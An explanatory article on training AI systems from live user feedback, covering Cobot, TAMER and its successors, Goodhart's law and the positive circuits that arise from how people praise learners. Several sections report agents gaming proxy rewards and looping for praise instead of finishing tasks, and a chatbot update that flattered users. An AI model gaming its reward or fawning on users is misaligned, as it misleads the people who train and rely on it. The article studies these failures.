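# Learning human preferences from live user feedback, and how that feedback misleads

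## What learning from live feedback means

Learning from live feedback is a way of training an AI system on the reactions of the people who use it. A robot's owner might say "good", a chatbot user might press a thumbs-up button, or a programmer might delete code that an assistant has just written. A training program turns each reaction into a small change in how the system behaves. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score comes from people instead of from fixed rules, as it would in a board game. These people see only part of what the system did and are usually not thinking about teaching it.

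### The loop

The process is a loop. The system acts, for example by answering a question, and a person responds with a rating, a complaint, a follow-up question or silence. Software records the response as a signal, usually a number attached to that answer. A training algorithm uses many such numbers to update the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing its next action or reply. People then respond to the updated system, but what they ask and how they rate may have changed in the meantime.

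Cobot was an early system that ran the whole loop. It was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users typed both speech and gestures. As Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*, it picked one of nine actions every few minutes, among them staying silent, introducing two users to each other and starting a "roll call", a local word game. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted gestures such as *hug* and *spank*, but gave them less weight. Between May and October 2000, it took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. That was enough to learn the tastes of a few people. A user whom the paper calls User M supplied 594 of the 3,171, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. For most users, the learned policy stayed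 close to random because they gave too little feedback.

Over the next decade, researchers used human feedback to train other agents, including programs that played Tetris or cooked in a simulated kitchen, and some physical robots. Knox and Stone (2014) survey this work in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, including their own TAMER, a framework that learns to predict a trainer's praise and criticism. The method reached the general public through language models, which at first learned mostly from paid raters who compared answers. Companies have since begun training models on feedback from their own users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, and Cursor can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

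The older method is to train once on a fixed set of labels. A developer hires annotators to choose between pairs of answers, trains a model on their choices and releases it. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a smaller one costs about $500,000. The annotators follow written instructions and often judge answers to questions they did not ask, so a bad answer does them no harm. Their labels also apply to the model that existed when they did the work, so if training then produces a new habit, the labels include no judgment of it. Users of a live system can react to the new habit the same day, but they can also reward it when it is bad for them.

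### Kinds of signal

People's reactions come in several forms, and each tells the learner something different:

- Evaluative feedback judges one action or reply. A user presses thumbs-up under a recipe.
- Comparison feedback ranks two behaviours. A chat app shows two drafts of an email and the user picks the second.
- Implicit feedback is behaviour that nobody meant as a rating. A user asks the same question again in other words.
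- A written comment says what was right or wrong: "Too long, and I asked for no nuts."
- A correction supplies the wanted behaviour. The owner of a household robot takes a vase off the shelf where the robot put it and sets it on the table.

A button press is almost a number already, but the designer has to guess how to turn other forms of feedback into one. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, scores a reply by scanning the user's next message for words of dissatisfaction and for preferences the user has had to repeat. The designer must also decide which action a signal refers to, a problem called credit assignment. Cobot's program credited every reward to the last action Cobot had started on its own, even when a user was rewarding Cobot's reply to someone who had spoken to it.

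Whether anyone asked for the feedback also matters. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) distinguish reactive feedback, which answers a request, from proactive feedback, which a person volunteers. A developer who requests ratings chooses which replies people rate, whereas users choose when to press an optional button, and they may well do so only when a reply is very good or very bad.

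### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

For a chatbot, the policy is a trained network that assigns a probability to every possible reply, given the conversation so far. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward. Because training may generate far more replies than people could rate, developers often add a reward model, a second network trained on past feedback to predict the feedback a new reply would get. Training then uses these predictions as the reward.

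Some learners count only the reward for the current action, and others look ahead. The discount factor, written γ, sets how far. It is a number from 0 to 1, and the learner maximises

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. With γ = 0 it counts for nothing, and the learner is myopic. When the reward comes from a programmed rule, Knox and Stone observe, γ is rarely below 0.9. The systems they surveyed that learned from human trainers mostly used lower values: 0.7 for Cobot and 0 for TAMER. The choice decides whether a learner can gain by doing something now that wins praise later.

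On-policy data is feedback on the behaviour of the version of the system now being trained. Feedback on an older version can mislead because it concerns replies the current version may no longer give.

The last term is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, after the measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers subtract it from the reward, so that training maximises

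$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{new policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy}).$$

The penalty grows when the new policy favours replies that the starting policy would almost never have given. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the starting policy, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

### What people value and what they report

Let V be the value a person would place on a reply if they had full information and time to reflect, and let F be the feedback they give. Developers train the model to raise F, or a reward model's prediction of F, in the hope of raising V. F is therefore a proxy signal, which developers measure and optimise in place of V.

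Knox and Stone draw a similar distinction between the task a trainer has in mind and the objective the learner maximises, and report many cases in which a learner did well on its objective but badly on the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) contrasts a proxy reward with a "true" one, and counts the proxy as faulty whenever the two rank outputs differently. F and V should also be compared by how they rank outputs, because a thumbs-up and a considered judgement have no common scale. But the survey's true reward is what developers want, whereas V is what the user would want. Meta's stated goal for its chatbot characters, for example, was engagement, which a developer can fully achieve without learning anything about V.

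V is an idealisation. Metz and colleagues point out that a true reward function may not exist where judgements are subjective and inconsistent, as in matters of taste. Researchers who want to measure the gap have to replace V with something they can check, such as whether an answer was correct. Still, the idea is hard to do without, because anyone who says that a popular, flattering answer was a bad one is appealing to something like V.

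F can part from V for at least five reasons.

The people who give feedback may not resemble the people who use the system. Of Cobot's 254 trainers, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. Praise is especially scarce. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 1.25% expressed satisfaction, while 26.5% refined or corrected an earlier request.

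People also judge by what they can see. A programmer sees that the code runs but may miss a security hole in it. When that happens, F is high and V is low, even though the programmer's feedback is sincere.

Live feedback also reflects whatever appeals to a person in the moment. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and features that delighted them at first could later annoy them. Flattery influences feedback too, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model fawn on users.

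Designers can misread user feedback. Cobot was learning even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would count as failure in most experiments. User M and another devoted trainer gave less feedback of either kind as its behaviour came to suit them, and Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users see no need to keep giving feedback. Interpreting their silence as indifference would therefore have been a mistake.

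Users can also give feedback to serve their own aims. Someone who wants a shared chatbot to adopt a political slant can praise every reply that leans that way. Cobot's designers expected a few users to do far more training than the rest, so they had it learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. This limited how much any one user could impose their preferences on the others.

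### Goodhart's law

A gap between F and V would do limited harm if it stayed the same size, but Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect it to grow: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin reworded it in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). For feedback, this means F may track V well across the replies a system gives today but badly across the replies that training on F will select.

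*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system chooses among three possible replies. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters like.

| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

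Before training, the reward's correlation with true quality is high, about 0.88, because the system almost always gives A or B and the reward ranks those two correctly. But C, the worst reply, gets the highest reward. A policy that maximises reward without any constraint therefore gives C every time, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.40.

With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 added to the same example, the best policy mostly shifts from B to A, and average quality rises to 0.82. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.005, it gives C about 69% of the time, and quality falls to 0.55. So the same faulty reward improves the system under light optimization pressure but damages it under heavy pressure. Goodhart's law is a tendency, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* reviews formal work in which the outcome depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are, compared with extreme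 values of the goal.

### Why developers use it

Paid labels are also a proxy for users' preferences. Lambert says ordinary preference training assumes that annotators in a controlled setting want what users want, and he suggests users' implicit feedback as a possible remedy. He warns, however, that the more specific a reward becomes, the more ways a strong optimiser may find to exploit it.

The most obvious advantage of live feedback is its cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten, whereas users react in the course of ordinary use and the expense is in filtering their reactions.

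Users also bring their real tasks. Jin and colleagues measured the variety of requests in WildChat and in two widely used annotated collections. WildChat scored 0.865 on their scale and the other two scored 0.848 and 0.751, so WildChat was only slightly more varied than the closer of the two. A stronger argument for live feedback may be that people with a real problem find out, at least sometimes, whether the answer solved it.

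Differences between users' preferences are harder to learn from annotators. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% answers a beginner could follow; 50% leaned towards full answers and 36% towards short ones. A language model inferred these preferences from past conversations, so the figures may not be exact. But a model trained on a single reward averaged over all users would give a large minority the wrong kind of answer.

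Direct comparisons of live feedback and reward models as sources of reward are less conclusive than they seem. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) tested a video recommender on live users. In one setting, training on their reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. But watch time is itself user behaviour, so the test shows that training on live behaviour is good at producing more behaviour of the same kind, not whether users were glad to have watched.

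Meta's team had millions of live conversations to draw on but still kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. Nie and colleagues found the user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five signals and used two: whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. They used these only to help select training examples.

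## Teaching an agent with praise and criticism as it acts

Feedback is easiest to learn from when one person watches one agent and reacts within a second or two to what it does, because the person is teaching on purpose and there is no need to average feedback from many people. The best-known method for this case is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) wanted people who cannot program to be able to use TAMER, so they gave trainers one key for praise and one for criticism.

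### How TAMER works

The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses a key when it does something good or bad. The program records the press as a number h, positive or negative, and divides the credit for it among the agent's recent actions, because people take a moment to react. It then adjusts a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback this trainer would give to action a in situation s. At every time step, the agent takes the available action with the highest predicted feedback, so a single press can change its next move.

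Fitting Ĥ is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. Here the trainer's presses are the labels. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which describes each situation and action by a list of numbers f (its features) and multiplies them by weights w to get a prediction. After a press, the weights change as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot \bar f)\,\bar f, \qquad \bar f = \sum_t c_t f_t$$

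$c_t$ is the share of credit that goes to step t, and $\bar f$ is an average of recent steps, weighted by how likely the trainer was to mean each one. The term in brackets is the error, which is the feedback received minus the feedback the model predicted. The step size α sets how far one press moves the weights. The agent will behave well if Ĥ ranks the actions as the trainer would, even if its predicted values are wrong.

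A reinforcement learner usually has to try random actions sometimes to discover better ones. TAMER mostly doesn't need to, because a trainer who dislikes what the agent is doing keeps punishing it until the agent predicts worse feedback for that action than for another, and then it tries the other. This fails for good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

When the trainer gives no feedback, the program changes nothing. If it recorded silence as h = 0, it would learn from that zero as it does from any other label, and its predictions for recent actions would move back towards zero. The agent would then start to lose what it had learned whenever a trainer looked away for a minute, or stopped because the agent was doing well, as Cobot's most devoted trainers did.

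TAMER is also fully myopic, meaning it ignores future feedback, because Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already looked ahead. A chess program rewarded only for winning must work out which of its many moves contributed to the win, while a person who sees a blunder can punish it immediately, knowing roughly where it leads. If feedback already reflects an action's long-term effects, the action with the best predicted feedback is the best action, and the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback. Proposals for approval-directed agents, which take whatever action an overseer would rate highest, rest on the same idea. Looking ahead also risks positive circuits, in which an agent repeats a loop of praised behaviour and never finishes the task.

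Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) say in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that a trainer has to micromanage a myopic agent, one that doesn't look ahead. Praising a myopic robot when it reaches the kitchen does not teach it that the left turn that got it there was right, so the trainer must praise the turn as well. Knox and Stone later built a version that looks ahead, the first such agent to learn successfully from a human trainer.

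### Which action earned the press

In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, the agent places less than one piece a second, so a press normally refers to the last piece. A faster agent has moved on by the time the trainer's finger comes down. TAMER deals with this by assuming a probability distribution p over reaction delays. If step t ran from $b_t$ to $a_t$ seconds before the press, its credit is the probability that the delay falls in that interval:

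$$c_t = \int_{a_t}^{b_t} p(x)\,dx$$

Knox and Stone always set p to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster.

Suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds and the trainer presses "good" at 1.0 second. If the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the trainer was reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the start. The three steps in that window each get a third of the credit. If the probability instead rises linearly from zero at a delay of 0.2 seconds to a peak at 0.5, then falls linearly to zero at 0.8, the middle step gets five ninths of the credit.

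| Step (seconds on the clock) | Action | Delay, if the trainer meant this step | Credit, even spread | Credit, peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | right | 0.8–1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | left | 0.6–0.8 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 0.4–0.6 | right | 0.4–0.6 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 0.6–0.8 | left | 0.2–0.4 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 0.8–1.0 | left | 0.0–0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two assumptions can lead the agent to learn opposite lessons from the same press. A very simple model might have one weight for left and one for right, both starting at zero, and a step size of 0.09. With the even spread, left gets two thirds of the credit, so its weight rises to 0.06 and the weight for right rises to 0.03, and the agent moves left next. With the peaked distribution, the weight for left rises to 0.04 and the weight for right to 0.05, so the agent moves right.

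Much of this should average out over many presses, since an action the trainer likes will appear in the window more often than the actions around it. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared credit windows of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds on a navigation task and reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%, differences much smaller than the variation between evaluations. The choice of window matters more when the window misses the right action altogether.

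### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, and Knox and Stone reported each trainer's third attempt. They compared the results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's score alone.

| Learner | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average per game | Games needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
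| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The agent learned very quickly, in three games, but the best autonomous program eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better.

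The second task was mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one of them. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so the program spread credit for each piece of feedback evenly over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the human-trained agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They had tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the human-trained agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and were about level with it after that.

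Results varied a good deal between trainers. Agents taught by the best five trainers beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while agents taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Technical training doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, though four is a very small group.

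### Adding the task's own reward

TAMER ignores any reward the task provides, which is why *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as reward replacement. Where a task reward exists, ignoring it wastes information. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call human feedback rich but flawed and the task's reward "poor yet flawless". In mountain car, the reward is −1 for every time step before the goal, so it doesn't show which push helped. The reward is flawless only in the sense that it defines the task, and a designer can still define the wrong task.

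They took two reward models from the earlier experiment, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of the 19, and tried eight ways of adding each to Sarsa(λ). That algorithm learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. In the most effective combination, the agent chose

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\,Q(s,a) + k\,\hat H(s,a)\,\right]$$

and k shrank by 2% after every episode, so the trainer's influence halved about every 34 episodes. The trainer's opinion affects what the agent tries, while Q learns only from the task's reward. Two other methods did well, and both also faded the trainer out gradually. One added Ĥ to the reward, and the other let the TAMER agent choose the action with a probability that fell over time. With the middling trainer's model, all three beat both TAMER and Sarsa(λ) over 500 episodes, and Sarsa(λ) mostly failed to catch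 up even with 1,000.

The gains were generally larger when Q started at low values. If Q starts high, trying an action lowers its estimated value, so an agent that follows the trainer's advice comes to rate the advised actions below the untried ones.

Knox and Stone also used Ĥ to score situations instead of actions, but this hardly helped. This suggests that the agent can learn from trainers' feedback which action is better in a given situation, but very little about whether the situation itself is good. However, the trainers may simply have adapted to a system that didn't use information about situations. The whole approach also needs a score that expresses what people want, which a person asking a chatbot for advice doesn't have.

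### From Atari to crowds of trainers

The original TAMER needed someone to choose the features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from the screen. They tested it on Atari Bowling, where the agent moves a bowler up and down, throws the ball and can put spin on it once. At the time, several reinforcement learning methods scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training.

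The input was the two most recent images, or 51,200 numbers, and a network with an input that large would normally need far more feedback than one person can give. Warnell and colleagues addressed this in two ways. Before any human took part, they trained one part of the network to compress images from random play into 100 numbers, which left only a small network for the trainer to teach. They also stored every piece of feedback and reused it. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, but the program made an extra update from stored feedback every 10 steps.

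The error measure changed as well. TAMER compares a press with a blended prediction for the whole window. Deep TAMER compares it with the prediction for each step separately and minimises

$$c_t\,\bigl(\hat H(s_t,a_t) - h\bigr)^2$$

so the predictions for all the steps in the window move towards the feedback, and the steps with more credit move further.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after about 7 minutes and passed a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did, which is possible because judging a throw is easier than making one. The original TAMER, with its linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images.

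Nine trainers is a small sample, and many studies of this kind had fewer, sometimes including the system's own designers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 people with no experience of the system. Instead of pressing keys, they moved a mouse up and down a scale while they watched, which gave a score at every step. The program assumed a fixed delay in this feedback, two seconds for bowling and one second for two maze games, and added the human score to the game's own reward. Unlike TAMER, which is myopic, GUIDE weighted future rewards heavily, with a discount factor of 0.99. A second network learned to imitate the trainer's scoring and took over when the trainer left after ten minutes.

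In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same algorithm's without a trainer, and up to 50% higher than an improved Deep TAMER's. In bowling, the methods performed about equally well. The 15 trainers who did best on a set of short cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, trained better agents than the group as a whole.

Robotics has moved further away from training with praise and criticism alone. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in which real people trained robots, and concluded that human feedback alone does not produce good behaviour. Developers commonly train the robot in simulation first, sometimes with artificial feedback, and then use human feedback to adjust it. Other developers ask the trainer for more than a rating of good or bad.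 *CueLearner* (2025) uses multiple-choice feedback about how to improve an action, which takes little more effort than a rating and shows the learner how to change.

### What the trainer has to supply

TAMER replaces the hard problem of assigning credit over a whole game with an easier one by relying on the trainer's judgment of each action. The trainer therefore has to watch closely, foresee where an action leads and judge by the same standards throughout.

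In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied a related kind of teaching, in which a person supervises a simulated car and takes the controls when it goes wrong. The experts were often late, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. The car learned less from late interventions than from prompt ones. A driver who grabs the wheel just before a tree shows the car how to avoid trees, but not how to avoid leaving the road. Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to pay less attention as the system improves. If they are right, a delay distribution that fits the first ten minutes of training will be wrong by the end. They asked experts afterwards roughly how late they had been, then searched a longer stretch of driving for the cause, which worked better than ignoring the delay. *Enhancing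 Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also treats the moment when a person steps in as evidence about what they want.

A system could also prompt trainers who forget to respond. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 44 people, who sorted crates beside a humanoid robot and rated whether it kept enough distance. One group could open the rating panel whenever they liked. For the other, it popped up after every third crate. Prompting produced more ratings, about nine per person against five, without making the work feel harder. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, against 78% of the voluntary ones, and the prompted ratings were a much poorer guide to how safe people said they had felt. The prompt appeared just after a successful delivery, which may have made people more generous. The robot didn't learn from the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how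 prompting would have affected its behaviour. Another approach is to make the agent more engaging. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues investigated whether an agent's behaviour outside the task could draw more and better feedback from its trainer.

Even an attentive trainer can teach the wrong thing if the robot perceives a different scene. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi five behaviours, such as approaching an object or turning away from it. The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training. Sessions failed most often because the object had moved out of range of the tracking cameras without the trainer noticing. Nexi was then responding to the object's old position while the trainer judged the response to the new one. They added an alarm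 that sounded whenever the system lost track of the object.

Judging an action before its results appear is a stronger demand on trainers, and it was hard to meet even in bowling. Trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues spread the credit for feedback evenly over the period 0.2 to 4 seconds before it. When they tried a peaked distribution instead, the agents learned less well, because it gives less than 1% of the credit to anything more than two seconds old, whereas the even spread gives it about half. The method worked because the results came soon enough to fall inside the window. Knox and Stone left open what to do when part of the behaviour is hidden or its results arrive late. Both problems are common when the agent is a chatbot giving medical advice or a coding assistant whose bugs surface a month later.

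Steady standards are the least realistic of the demands, because trainers may expect more of an agent as it improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers and found that the same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of play at different times. They suspect shifting standards, though tiredness or lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. Their method therefore uses scores only in comparison with others given close in time. It turns ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, into 45 comparisons, counts very small differences as ties, and trains a reward model on the comparisons.

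With the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 it fell slightly behind GUIDE in one of the maze games, because a careless trainer's comparisons are no better than their scores. Ji and Chen then had all 50 reward models vote on each comparison. Agents trained on the votes did best in both groups, and in the maze games they beat agents trained on a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. But everyone in these games wanted the same thing, so the vote had no minority preferences to override. A vote of 50 cannot do what TAMER was meant to do, which was to let one person teach an agent to behave as that person liked.

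## What people mean when they praise or criticise a learner

A person who presses "good" while an agent is working could mean at least three things. They could be giving the agent a reward, marking its action as correct, or saying that it is doing better than before, as parents often do when they praise a toddler's drawing. The program receives the same number in each case, so the designer has to choose an interpretation, and each one calls for a different algorithm.

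If praise is a quantity to accumulate, the agent should look for the behaviour that brings the most praise over time, as in standard reinforcement learning. If praise is a label on the action, the agent should learn which actions the trainer calls good and take those, without adding up praise over time. This is roughly how TAMER works. If praise is a comment on progress, its meaning depends on how the agent was behaving at the time, so the agent should only make the action somewhat more likely than it is now, rather than store the praise as a fact about the action.

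For a single choice, such as which of two levers to press, all three readings lead to much the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when a task takes several steps or training goes on for a while.

### A bias towards praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied how untrained people use a reward signal. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. Sophie ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns to accumulate reward, with a discount factor of 0.75. Trainers used a mouse to send any reward from −1 to 1, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it.

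On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers already praised more than they criticised in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie could do the task, so Sophie's improvement doesn't explain the imbalance. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that some people stopped criticising because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

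Trainers also used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described them as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of the robot. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so the reward must have meant something like "pick this up". The algorithm could not use the reward that way and treated it as feedback on what had already happened.

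Knox and Stone found an even stronger bias toward praise in their own records. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more praise than criticism in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game mostly gave praise.

### Positive circuits

Generous praise does little harm to a learner that treats it as a label, as long as the best action still gets the highest score. It can ruin a learner that adds praise up. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step back, and the episode ends at the goal. An agent one step away can finish and collect 1. Or it can step back, step forward and repeat this forever, which is worth

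$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 this comes to about 24.6, and looping is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above roughly 0.82. The policy that collects the most praise therefore never reaches the goal, even though the trainer has never praised a wrong step. To make finishing the better choice at γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to reward the last step about 25 times as much as any other, or punish each step back almost as strongly as they praise a step forward.

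This loop is a positive circuit. Knox and Stone first looked for such loops in old data. They took the reward models of 19 mountain car trainers and had a new agent maximise each model's predicted praise at various discount factors (γ). The agents performed as badly as the experiment allowed with all 19 models at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. They received more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. However, the trainers had been teaching a myopic agent, and might have taught differently if it had looked ahead.

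To check this, Knox and Stone recruited people online to train agents live in a maze of 30 squares, with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 trainers whose sessions counted, 35 gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those who punished more than they praised. Some people did adapt, and most trainers punished more than they praised when the discount factor was 0.99 or 1. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

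Part of the problem is that the agent receives no more praise once it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone therefore repeated the experiment with 107 trainers and a continuing task, in which reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and later rewards still counted. In the worked example, an agent that always steps forward would then earn +1 at every step, a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, and looping would no longer earn more. Agents with discount factors of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about as well as myopic ones.

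The agents that gave the most weight to future reward had also learned where the goal was, not just one route to it. Of the 19 agents successfully trained at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the best path. When Knox and Stone blocked that path near the goal, nine of the 19 found another way round. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. An agent that has learned where the goal is can cope with changes the trainer never thought about, and this ability is the main thing a designer gives up by choosing a myopic learner.

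The method worked in a maze small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, programs usually concentrate on situations close to the agent's current one. When Knox and Stone tried such a program in the continuing maze, its agents took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the full calculation. They suspected that praise had again caused the delay. Unvisited squares start with a value of zero, so a little praise makes familiar squares look better and the agent stays near them. For practical use, they still recommended myopic learning.

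### Reinforcement or communication

A positive circuit is a teaching mistake only if the trainer expects the learner to collect praise. A trainer who uses praise to mean "correct" can praise every correct step without thinking about loops. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used this difference to test what people mean by their feedback.

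Ho and colleagues asked online participants to teach virtual dogs to follow a garden path to a house while keeping off the flowerbeds. In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by 24 dogs, using a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. Even after these judgements were taken into account, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat. The wording of the scale made little difference. When one group could use only physical treatment and another only words, 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second created such loops.

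People might correct the problem once they saw a learner exploit it. So 180 people trained dogs that learned from their feedback. Some of the dogs ran algorithms that maximise reward. Others treated each piece of feedback as evidence about the policy the teacher wanted, written π*, and updated their estimate with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

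Here $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Praise for a step makes every policy that includes the step more probable. Praising it a hundred times raises the estimated probability that the step is right, but creates no incentive to go back and repeat it.

People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that interpreted feedback as evidence consistently learned to go into the house. The reward-maximising dogs kept exploiting the praise for walking along the path, and their trainers praised those steps no less than other trainers did. Ho and colleagues got similar results with dogs that never made random moves, and with a virtual four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom. In simulations, all the reward-maximising dogs learned the task when the teacher rewarded only arrival at the house and punished walking backwards or into the flowers.

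Agents that were better at maximising reward generally did worse at the task they were being taught. Dogs that planned with a map of the garden completed the task less often than dogs that learned by trial and error. Knox and Stone found a similar pattern after adding a pit to their maze. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, agents with the cruder planner succeeded more often than agents with the thorough one, perhaps because the cruder planner was worse at finding positive circuits.

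These experiments are stronger evidence against accumulation than for labelling. In the first, 15 of the 39 participants gave feedback that closely matched a right-or-wrong label on each step. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step into the flowers. They seem to have been judging where the dog was standing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, identified only one participant who taught as if the dog were a reward-maximiser.

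Learners also have a reason to interpret praise instead of just trying to earn it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading, but someone who wrote that way only to earn praise should stop when the praise does. People who are punished seem to look for meaning in the punishment too. In experiments reported in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

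### The same step, praised and punished

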